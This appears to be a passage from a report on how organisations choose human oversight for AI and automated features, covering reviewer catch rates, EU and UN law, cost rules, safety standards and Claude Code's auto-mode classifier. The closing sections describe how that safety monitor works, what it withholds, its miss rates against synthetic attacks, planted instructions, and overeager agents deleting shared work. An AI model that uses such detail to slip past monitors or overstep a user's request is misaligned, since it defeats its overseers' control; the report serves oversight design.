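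The time a reviewer needs depends on how much the prompt explains. People who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each and still blocked more than half of the unwanted ones. Reviewing code takes longer. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defect. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects, while beginners caught 17%.

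Reviewing and revising a structured plan took 18 minutes on average, including the agent's revision time, compared with 8.2 minutes for an ordinary plan. An organisation can reasonably spend 18 minutes on a change to a production database, but not on every command an agent runs. Requiring careful approval therefore means choosing the few actions that justify that time and giving the reviewer enough time to review each one.

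## What the law requires of a single feature

For some features, the law determines whether a person must take part, but it rarely does so feature by feature. The EU's AI Act ties its oversight duties to an AI system and the purpose its maker offers it for. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, ties its duties to decisions about people. UN rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, place some duties on each feature and others on the manufacturer. A product with one unsupervised feature can therefore comply with one law and break another.

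### The AI Act: the system and its purpose

The main oversight duties in the AI Act (2024) apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment. It is also normally high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, defines the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

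This classification does not depend on how much a feature does without a human. A coding agent in an auto-execution mode could delete a company's database, but writing software is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not normally apply. They would apply if the company scheduled the same agent to screen job applications. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general tool for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

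Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

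The Act contains no general requirement for prior approval. Live supervision or later review may be enough if it can keep the risk down. The oversight duty applies to the system, but a provider can hardly work out what is proportionate without looking at each feature, since risk and autonomy vary between features. The Act also sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that oversight must catch, but a provider would struggle to call its oversight effective if it relied on prompts like those in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

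The much more specific Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The article in effect requires prior approval for one function, so using the same cameras to count visitors doesn't require a second person.

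The second person adds less if both tend to miss the same errors, as the testers and the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. Making the two check separately stops one from copying the other, but both can still misread the same blurred photograph.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record who verified each match. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Later review of an unsupervised feature depends on these logs, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to read them. Other articles impose the duty to monitor the system.

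Article 6(3) exempts systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a human has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. The Act's examples include software that detects duplicates among a large number of applications. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why.

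The exemption applies to a system, so the treatment of a feature can depend on whether it is a system by itself or part of a larger one. A duplicate finder sold on its own may be exempt. If a company builds it into a tool that ranks applicants, the whole tool is high-risk, even if the finder is harmless.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Adding an unsupervised feature to an older product might well be such a change.

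### The GDPR: the decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a company breaks it even if nobody complains.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

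Under the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee just confirms whatever the software recommends. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while the lender made the decision.

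The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

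In a product with several features, a feature that only produces a number may therefore be making the decision, even if another feature, or another company, sends the letter. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also concerned two separate companies, so applying it to two features used by one employer extends its reasoning, though in a natural way.

### A recruitment tool under both laws

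Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses a tool that scores each from 0 to 100. The tool rejects everyone below 30 without human involvement and sends the others to a recruiter, who sees their scores. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Applicants | What happens | Likely position under GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 400 | The tool sends a rejection | Automated decision |
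| 30 to 49 | 200 | The recruiter rejects 198 | Possibly an automated decision, depending on how far the recruiter relies on the score |
| 50 and above | 400 | The recruiter reads each application and often departs from the score | Human decision |

Under the AI Act, the tool is one high-risk system for all 1,000 applicants, because its purpose is to filter job applications. The provider can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, since the tool profiles applicants when it scores them. Article 14 therefore covers the automatic rejections as well as the ranking, but it does not require a person to approve each rejection. The provider might instead let the recruiter suspend automatic rejection, see why the tool rejected someone, and put that person back in the pool.

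The employer could also later review 40 of the 400 rejections, chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 were wrong, the sample would contain two of them on average, but about 12% of the time it would contain none. In that case, even a recruiter who recognised every mistake would conclude that the feature was working well. Larger or repeated samples would reduce that risk. Either would need the records that Article 12 provides for.

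The GDPR is stricter about the 400 low scorers. Losing a job opportunity is a significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the employer needs one of the exceptions. Under the 2018 guidelines, automatic sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post. Reading 400 applications for three minutes each would take only 20 hours, so necessity is hard to argue here. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who fears losing the chance of a job is not free to refuse. Consent would be more convincing if applicants could choose a human reader at no disadvantage.

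In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer that relies on necessity should check whether this has become law.

The 200 applicants in the middle are the difficult group. The recruiter rejected 99% of them, which resembles the near-automatic refusals in the SCHUFA case, but a careful recruiter's decisions would also match the tool's scores if the scores were accurate. The employer could test which explanation is right by hiding the scores for a random half of this group. If the recruiter invites 20 of 100 applicants when the score is hidden and one of 100 when it is visible, the score is largely deciding the outcome. The employer would then have a second automated decision in a feature that its inventory lists as supervised.

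If the employer replaced the model with a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, the software would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. But the rejection would still be a decision made solely by automated means, so Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

### UN driving rules: the feature and its maker

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, where regulators have started to write rules for individual features. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate requirements for systems that assist a supervising driver. Supervised motorway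 driving and a parking feature that needs no supervisor can therefore fall under different regulations, even in the same car.

The EU aligned several of its definitions with the UN framework in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a feature of an automated driving system (ADS) as "an application of an ADS designed specifically for use within an ODD". ODD, or operational design domain, is the industry's term for operating conditions. Software that can drive on motorways and park in garages would have two features, even if the same code runs both. The EU adds separate technical requirements for valet parking.

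Manufacturers have to describe the operating conditions in detail, including geographic limits, types of road, weather, lighting and traffic. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's summary of the January 2026 draft, adds that the system must notify users immediately whether a feature has turned on when they try to activate it. Otherwise, a driver may wrongly believe that the feature is on and stop watching the road.

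The rules also distinguish features by whether they need a "fallback user", a person ready to take over when asked. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. An equivalent rule for a coding agent would specify what happens to a half-finished database change when nobody answers a prompt.

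The manufacturer, as an organisation, must run an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing risk from development until after sale. It must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* also lists duties to monitor and report how the system performs on the road and to equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

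In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that regulators will rely more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley notes that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements. This leaves room for new designs, but it also means regulators must judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

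Drafters are still working out where to write "system" and where to write "feature". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, which would replace "The ADS" with "An ADS feature" in the guidance on operating outside the design conditions. The wording matters because a car that leaves a garage for the motorway has left the design conditions of its parking feature but may have entered those of its motorway feature.

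They are also debating how to tell whether a fallback user is ready. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed dropping a test based on steering wheel contact. According to summaries collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the person would instead have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the areas that matter for driving, and respond properly to the handover. If adopted, these criteria would measure what the person is doing, whereas SAE International's levels record only the person's role in the system's design.

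The rules exist in two versions with the same technical requirements. One is UN Regulation No. 185, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. According to a United Nations treaty notice of 30 July (2026), it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must turn into national law. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is drafting mandatory standards based on it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text.

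### Whether to regulate systems or features

The best reason to regulate whole systems is that a company can divide its product into features so that no single one appears to make the decision. SCHUFA argued in its defence that it only produced the scores and that the lender made the decision. A recruitment company could likewise describe its scoring as preparation and its cut-off as a setting that the customer chose. A law that covers the whole system, as the AI Act does, makes such a division less useful. It also covers faults that arise between features, such as when a duplicate finder wrongly merges two applicants and the ranking scores them as one.

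The advantage of regulating features instead is that good oversight of most of a product cannot hide a lack of oversight in one part. In the recruitment example, a person sees 60% of the applications, which the employer could present as substantial human involvement, but this does not help the 400 people whom the tool rejected without human review. A feature rule is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check the log to see whether two people confirmed a face match, while it is open to argument whether people can "effectively" oversee a whole system.

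Specific rules take a long time to write, however. Sidley puts the work on the UN driving rules at roughly ten years, and developers of software agents add features far faster. Legislators could not keep up by writing a separate rule for each new feature of a coding agent, but they could require the maker to state the operating conditions and the human's role for every feature, and hold the maker responsible for how the features work together. The UN rules come close to this for cars, and US policy on medical products with several functions similarly considers how the other functions affect the regulated one.

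Under current law, a company has to do much of this work itself. For each feature in its inventory, it needs to know whether the feature belongs to a high-risk system, whether it makes or largely determines a significant decision about a person, and whether a sector rule requires a particular check. A coding agent's auto-execution mode will often meet none of these conditions. The company can then largely choose its own oversight, even though the feature could do serious damage.

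## Choosing the oversight for each feature

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company has to decide for each feature whether a person should approve the feature's actions, watch it work, review the results later or do none of these. The choice depends on how much harm an error could do and how much of that harm each check would prevent. A serious risk isn't enough reason to add an approval prompt, because people who approve actions without checking them leave most of the risk in place.

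### Five ratings

The ratings should describe the worst plausible error within the feature's operating conditions. For example, the Summon crashes in NHTSA's report were low-speed impacts, but a car moving among pedestrians could injure one.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Minutes of rework | Lost work, money or confidential data | Injury, or a loss the organisation might not survive |
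| How hard is it to reverse? | One step restores everything | Repair is partial or expensive | Repair is impossible |
| Whom does it affect? | Only the user | Some colleagues or customers | Large numbers of people, or anyone who never agreed to the risk |
| How soon would someone notice? | Before anyone relies on the result | Within days | After the harm has spread, or never |
| Could a human intervene in time? | Yes, even after a distraction | Only if already watching | No |

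Adding the ratings into one score would be a mistake, because a good rating for early detection would then offset a bad rating for a fatal injury. The ratings also affect one another, since late detection can make an error irreversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is easy to reverse on day 10 but permanent if nobody notices it for six weeks.

The answer to the last question depends on speed. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that a driver who has stopped paying attention needs about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. In that time, a car travels about 310 metres at 70 miles per hour and about 14 metres at walking pace. A coding agent can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, so watching it work would not prevent the deletion.

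### From the ratings to a type of oversight

A company can use the ratings to choose the oversight in this order:

1. Remove any power that the feature doesn't need, starting with those that could do severe, irreversible harm.
2. If the worst remaining error is minor and easy to reverse, require no human check.
3. If someone would notice an error while it is still reversible, choose later review, and schedule the review within that period.
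4. If the harm would develop slowly enough for a person to stop it, choose live supervision, provided that person can see what is going wrong.
5. If the harm would happen at once and be hard to reverse, choose prior approval, provided the reviewer can tell what the action will do.
6. If none of these checks would work, narrow the operating conditions or improve the feature until its own safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, leave the feature out.

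For five simplified features, the procedure gives these results:

| Feature | Ratings that decide the choice | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising messages, with no power to send or change anything | Minor harm, and the originals are still there | None |
| Editing files under version control | Reversible, and a developer sees the changes before release | Later review |
| Driving an empty car at walking pace | Possible injury, but a person nearby can stop the car | Live supervision |
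| Emailing customers | Irreversible, and it affects people outside the company | Prior approval |
| Erasing a production database and its backups | Severe, immediate and irreversible | Prohibition |

The company may need to reconsider its oversight of the email feature. If the agent sends 200 messages a day, the person approving them will probably stop reading them closely. The company could let the agent send standard replies without approval and require approval only for messages that promise a refund or disclose personal data, treating the two as separate features.

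### When a check is worth its cost

Every check takes time, so a company needs a way to decide which ones to keep. A check is worth its cost when

**p × L × (1 − r) × c > k**

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of that loss that the company can recover, c is the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and k is the cost of one check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

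Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a developer whose time costs $100 an hour takes five seconds to answer a prompt. Each prompt costs about 14 cents. The developer answers 10,000 prompts for each harmful action, at a total cost of about $1,390. If the developer caught every harmful action, approval would be worthwhile whenever the unrecoverable loss, L × (1 − r), was above $1,390. The break-even loss is higher with the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers:

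| Check | Catch rate | Break-even unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $27,800 |
| Human approval, average | 13.6% | $10,200 |
| Classifier | 89% | $1,560 |
| Human approval added to the classifier | 0.57 percentage points more | $244,000 |

The last row is the most useful for a company that already has a classifier. Under these assumptions, routine approval on top of the classifier is worth paying for only if a harmful action could cost the company about $250,000 or more.

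To make the comparison easy, the table uses a cost of 14 cents per action for the classifier, but the real cost is different and includes the time people lose when it blocks something harmless. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, cites a false-positive rate of 0.4% that Anthropic reported for real traffic. If each mistaken block takes two minutes of a developer's time, the average cost of these blocks is 1.3 cents per action. The break-even loss would then be about $150, plus an amount to cover computing costs.

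A slower human check can be better value than a fast one. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each and caught 59.6% of the unwanted ones. At the same wage and the same p, this check breaks even at about $3,700, while the five-second prompt breaks even at $10,200. Developers might not match that catch rate because the tasks were different, but saving three seconds isn't worthwhile if it means nobody reads the request.

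Companies can afford careful review when they reserve it for risky actions. Suppose 1% of database migrations would cause harm, and a specialist who spends 18 minutes reviewing each migration would catch half of the harmful ones. Each review costs $30, so it breaks even if a harmful migration would cause an unrecoverable loss of $6,000, and many production databases are worth far more than that.

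Backups can reduce losses more than either kind of approval. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $50,000, and a nightly backup makes 90% of that recoverable. Prompts with a 13.6% catch rate would reduce the loss by only 13.6% on average, and the $5,000 left after the backup is too small to justify adding them. A company should test whether its backups can restore the data before it spends money on more approvals. The unrecoverable part of the loss should include the time needed to restore the data.

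The cost of a check also includes any delay. If a scheduled task stops for approval at 2 a.m. and the wait until morning costs $50, the break-even loss at a 13.6% catch rate rises to about $3.7 million. For most such tasks, limiting what the task can do and reviewing the results later makes more sense.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule compares averages, which is reasonable for losses that a company can absorb many times but a poor guide to a loss it could suffer only once. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $100 million loss that would bankrupt its owner. The chance of bankruptcy within a year is about 9.5%. Human approval with a 13.6% catch rate would reduce it to 8.3%, and a classifier with an 89% catch rate would reduce it to 1.1%. Both checks satisfy the cost rule, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. Removing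 the agent's ability to cause the loss would reduce the chance to zero.

The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A parking feature might save thousands of owners a short walk and injure one pedestrian. In a simple sum, the owners' convenience could outweigh the injury, although the pedestrian gains nothing and never agreed to the risk. Companies may also leave out harm they don't have to pay for. The rule can help compare ways of protecting bystanders, but it should not be used to decide whether to protect them, and it cannot override a legal minimum.

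For a new feature, nobody knows p. The break-even loss for ordinary approval is about $1,020 if one action in 1,000 is harmful, and about $102,000 if one in 100,000 is. Even after 1,000 actions without harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence limit. It would take about 30,000 harmless actions to lower that limit to one in 10,000, even if the feature and its working conditions stayed the same.

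Attackers make both p and c harder to estimate because they can choose when to strike and what to try. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks at Anthropic's request. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a higher miss rate than Anthropic reported on tasks where the user's intent was clear but the permitted scope was not. A company should therefore try several values of p and c before it drops a check.

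Finally, the rule treats each prompt separately, although people's catch rates may fall as they see more prompts. Suppose a session includes ten requests to change production data, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 unrecoverable loss. With a catch rate of 17%, approval prevents $85 of losses on average. If 50 routine prompts come first and reduce the catch rate to 5%, approval of the ten production changes prevents only $25. The routine prompts therefore add an average of $60 in losses and use about $7 of the developer's time.

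Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, but the example shows that a prompt can have a downside even if answering it takes no time. Before adding a prompt, a company should consider how it might affect people's responses to later ones.

### Prohibitions and mandatory approval

Because the cost rule can fail in these ways, a company should decide about some actions in advance. A fixed prohibition is best for an action the feature doesn't need that could do severe, irreversible harm. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, prohibits actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic calls these prohibitions "hard denies", and the classifier is meant to block such actions even if the user asks for them.

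A hard deny restricts auto mode more than the user, who can still leave that mode or run the command by hand. An organisation that wants a firmer limit has to withhold the access itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends access controls in preference to written instructions for this reason. An agent without permission to write to a database can't change it, however it interprets its prompt. The drug company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, by default confines agents in outside vendors' products to those vendors' own platforms.

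Prohibitions can also create work for employees. If an agent cannot delete customer records, for example, an employee has to handle customers' requests for erasure. Mandatory approval is more suitable for actions that are dangerous but sometimes necessary. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

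*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to combine these rules. The software applies prohibitions first, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. This order prevents an allow rule from overriding a prohibition. How often the software prompts a person then depends on how well someone has written the prohibitions and the low-risk list.

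A request for mandatory approval should look different from an ordinary prompt, or people may answer both in the same way. IMDA suggests keeping requests short, making the risk clear and, for high-risk actions, requiring the reviewer to write a justification. It also recommends denying an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. Denying a database migration halfway through could leave the data in a worse state than finishing it or never starting, so the reviewer should approve the whole migration before it begins.

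### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers have a more formal way to rate hazards. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for fatal ones. Exposure, from 0 to 4, is the chance of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from 0 to 3, is how difficult it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm, so a higher number means less control.

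When none of the numbers is zero, engineers can add them to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. For lower totals, the standard requires only ordinary quality management, known as QM. A fault that could kill someone (3), in a situation drivers meet very often (4), with little chance of avoiding the harm (3), is ASIL D. If most drivers could easily avoid the harm (1), the same fault would be ASIL B.

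An ASIL determines how rigorous the engineering must be rather than what a human must do, but the controllability number used to set it makes the assumption about human help explicit. Brewer and colleagues tested that assumption for a lane-keeping system. They rated five hazards at Level 2, where the driver must supervise, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one. With the inattentive driver, four of the five rose from ASIL B to ASIL D. The fifth, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, was already at D.

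The same feature can thus need much stricter engineering if its designers do not trust the driver to pay attention. An unsupervised feature has no driver to rely on. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5 and chose the worst controllability number. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same number for Level 3 and above in general, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. An unsupervised feature should not be rated as more controllable because a person might happen to be nearby.

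Operating conditions can make up for some of that missing help. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) rated a system that moves delivery vans around a depot without drivers. Below 10 miles per hour, with restricted pedestrian access, five of its six safety goals needed only QM and the sixth needed ASIL A. At 10 to 25 miles per hour, with pedestrians free to walk anywhere, three goals rose to ASIL C, including the goal of keeping an emergency stop available at all times.

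The published ratings leave out slow driving among people who can walk anywhere, as is usual in a public car park. The analysis also contains an arithmetic error. It allows a van to continue for three seconds after losing its connection, based on a travel distance of 10 metres at 15 miles per hour. The actual distance is about 20 metres, twice the assumed range of the van's own sensors. The van should still brake for obstacles those sensors detect, but the error shows why someone needs to check the numbers behind a rating.

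### User roles for AI agents

AI researchers have proposed scales that focus more directly on the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the agent's design gives its user:

- **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over.
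- **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the agent works alone, and the user can read its logs or shut it down.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's capabilities. Their example is an agent that has the same tools and research question at every level of autonomy. It suggests search terms when the user is an operator doing the research, and writes the whole report when the user is an observer. A company can therefore lower a feature's autonomy without using a weaker model.

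The scale doesn't measure risk. An agent that can empty a bank account is more dangerous than one that can only use a calculator. Yet the first could rank lower in autonomy, if its user is an approver and the calculator agent's user is an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that an agent that acts alone and one that needs only a simple approval may pose similar risks. They also list "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at the approver level.

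The observer level also covers both live supervision and later review. One user might watch the agent continuously, ready to switch it off, while another might read the log the next morning. The difference is crucial if the agent can do irreversible damage overnight.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. But an agent that does a task badly would get a lower autonomy level than one that does it well, even if neither ever asks for permission. Testing which actions an agent takes without asking is more useful for deciding how to oversee it.

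### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework comes closer to a full procedure for choosing oversight. IMDA asks companies to assess the impact and likelihood of an error. The impact depends on the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether they can be reversed. The likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and contact with untrusted data. IMDA does not provide a formula for combining these factors, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same feature.

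One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might make the method more concrete. Dayos, a business software company, asked three questions about each type of request to its IT help desk: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it was realistic for a human to review each step. It then set three levels of oversight:

| Share of requests | Examples | Oversight |
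|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts after the person making the request confirms, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | An engineer approves each proposed fix |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes | The agent is not allowed to act |

Most of this is sensible, but access requests seem to be in the wrong group. An administrator can withdraw someone's access to a confidential file, but the person may already have read it, so a review every two weeks could come too late. The person who confirms the action is also the one who wanted the access. Under the five ratings, routine access to a shared calendar could stay automatic, while access to confidential files would need approval from someone other than the requester.

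### The same features under all three schemes

The schemes can lead to different decisions about the same feature. The table applies them to the depot vans and to a hypothetical agent that permanently deletes expired customer records overnight. Part of the comparison goes beyond the schemes' intended uses, because ISO 26262 was not written for the deletion agent and IMDA's framework concentrates on agents built on generative AI.

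| Scheme | Driverless vans moving slowly where pedestrian access is restricted | Agent permanently deleting customer records overnight |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | QM or ASIL A | No ASIL, because an error would not injure anyone |
| Feng and colleagues | Observer | Observer |
| IMDA | Points to approval, because an injury is serious and irreversible | Approval, because the deletion is permanent |

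For the vans, ISO 26262 is the best guide. Approving each journey would achieve little, because the approver cannot know whether a worker will later step in front of the van. Keeping people out of its path and limiting its speed would do more. IMDA also recommends such limits, but its triggers for approval depend on what is at stake, regardless of how likely the harm is.

IMDA's framework works better for the customer records than ISO 26262, which does not cover lost data, or the observer label, which describes the user's role but not whether that role is adequate. Approval is one reasonable choice. Later review would also be enough if the agent moved records to a holding area for 30 days before deleting them, and an employee checked a list of them each week and restored any moved by mistake. The employee would need to be able to recognise a record that should have stayed.

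None of the schemes requires a company to measure how often human reviewers catch errors before relying on them. ISO 26262 includes an estimate of what people can do, and IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how long they take. Rejection rates and review times can indicate a problem, but a company also needs to test whether its reviewers catch the errors that matter.

### When to rate a feature again

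Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen when a rating relies on a human response that doesn't come. Its MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was concerned that the pilots' responses in the accidents had not matched those assumptions. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that, according to the NTSB's chairman, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had made the same assumptions.

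Boeing had also concluded that several mistaken activations were no worse than one. An international review, quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), traced this conclusion to another assumption, that the crew would rebalance the aircraft after every activation. The NTSB also concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts might affect the pilots, according to a summary of its *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*. Press investigations in 2019 reported that during development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail but had not fully redone its safety assessment.

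A similar problem can arise when an AI feature gains new powers. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum autonomy level with particular tools in a particular environment. Changing the tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal. For example, an agent that could previously only read a database might need approval in new situations once it can also change the data.

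A company can apply the same principle without a certificate. It should rate a feature again whenever the feature gains a tool or a login, starts operating under wider conditions, or is shown to draw different responses from people than the company assumed in its rating. It may also need to rate a feature again when a change to another feature gives the same reviewer more prompts to answer.

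## Auto-execution modes in coding agents

An *auto-execution mode* lets a coding agent act without a human approving each action, so a single setting covers everything from fixing a typo to deleting a colleague's work. The amount of oversight the mode needs depends on how it sorts those actions. Claude Code's auto mode is a good example to examine because Anthropic has published its decision steps, error rates and default rules.

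### How auto mode decides

Anthropic tuned the classifier in auto mode mainly to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. An honest mistake might be deleting a shared resource that the agent took for a test copy. The classifier is also meant to block harmful actions that come from planted instructions or from a model pursuing its own goals.

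Each action the agent proposes goes through these steps, and the first one that applies normally settles the matter:

1. Claude Code checks the saved rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets the action through.
2. Actions that only read information pass, and so do ordinary edits to files in the project folder.
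3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent looks for another way to continue.

Anthropic relies on version control for reviewing project edits, but an edit could still destroy uncommitted work, which version control can't restore. Version-control data, shell startup files and most of the agent's own configuration get more protection, because the classifier reviews changes to them even if an allow rule applies.

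Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. A setting suspends such rules in auto mode and sends almost every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short delay to each one.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally.

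Both stages receive the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

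Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at spotting overeager behaviour. Given only the actions, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

### "Clean up old branches"

In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them.

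The agent first lists the branches on the server, which passes without review because it only reads information. It then selects the branches whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command to delete them from the server.

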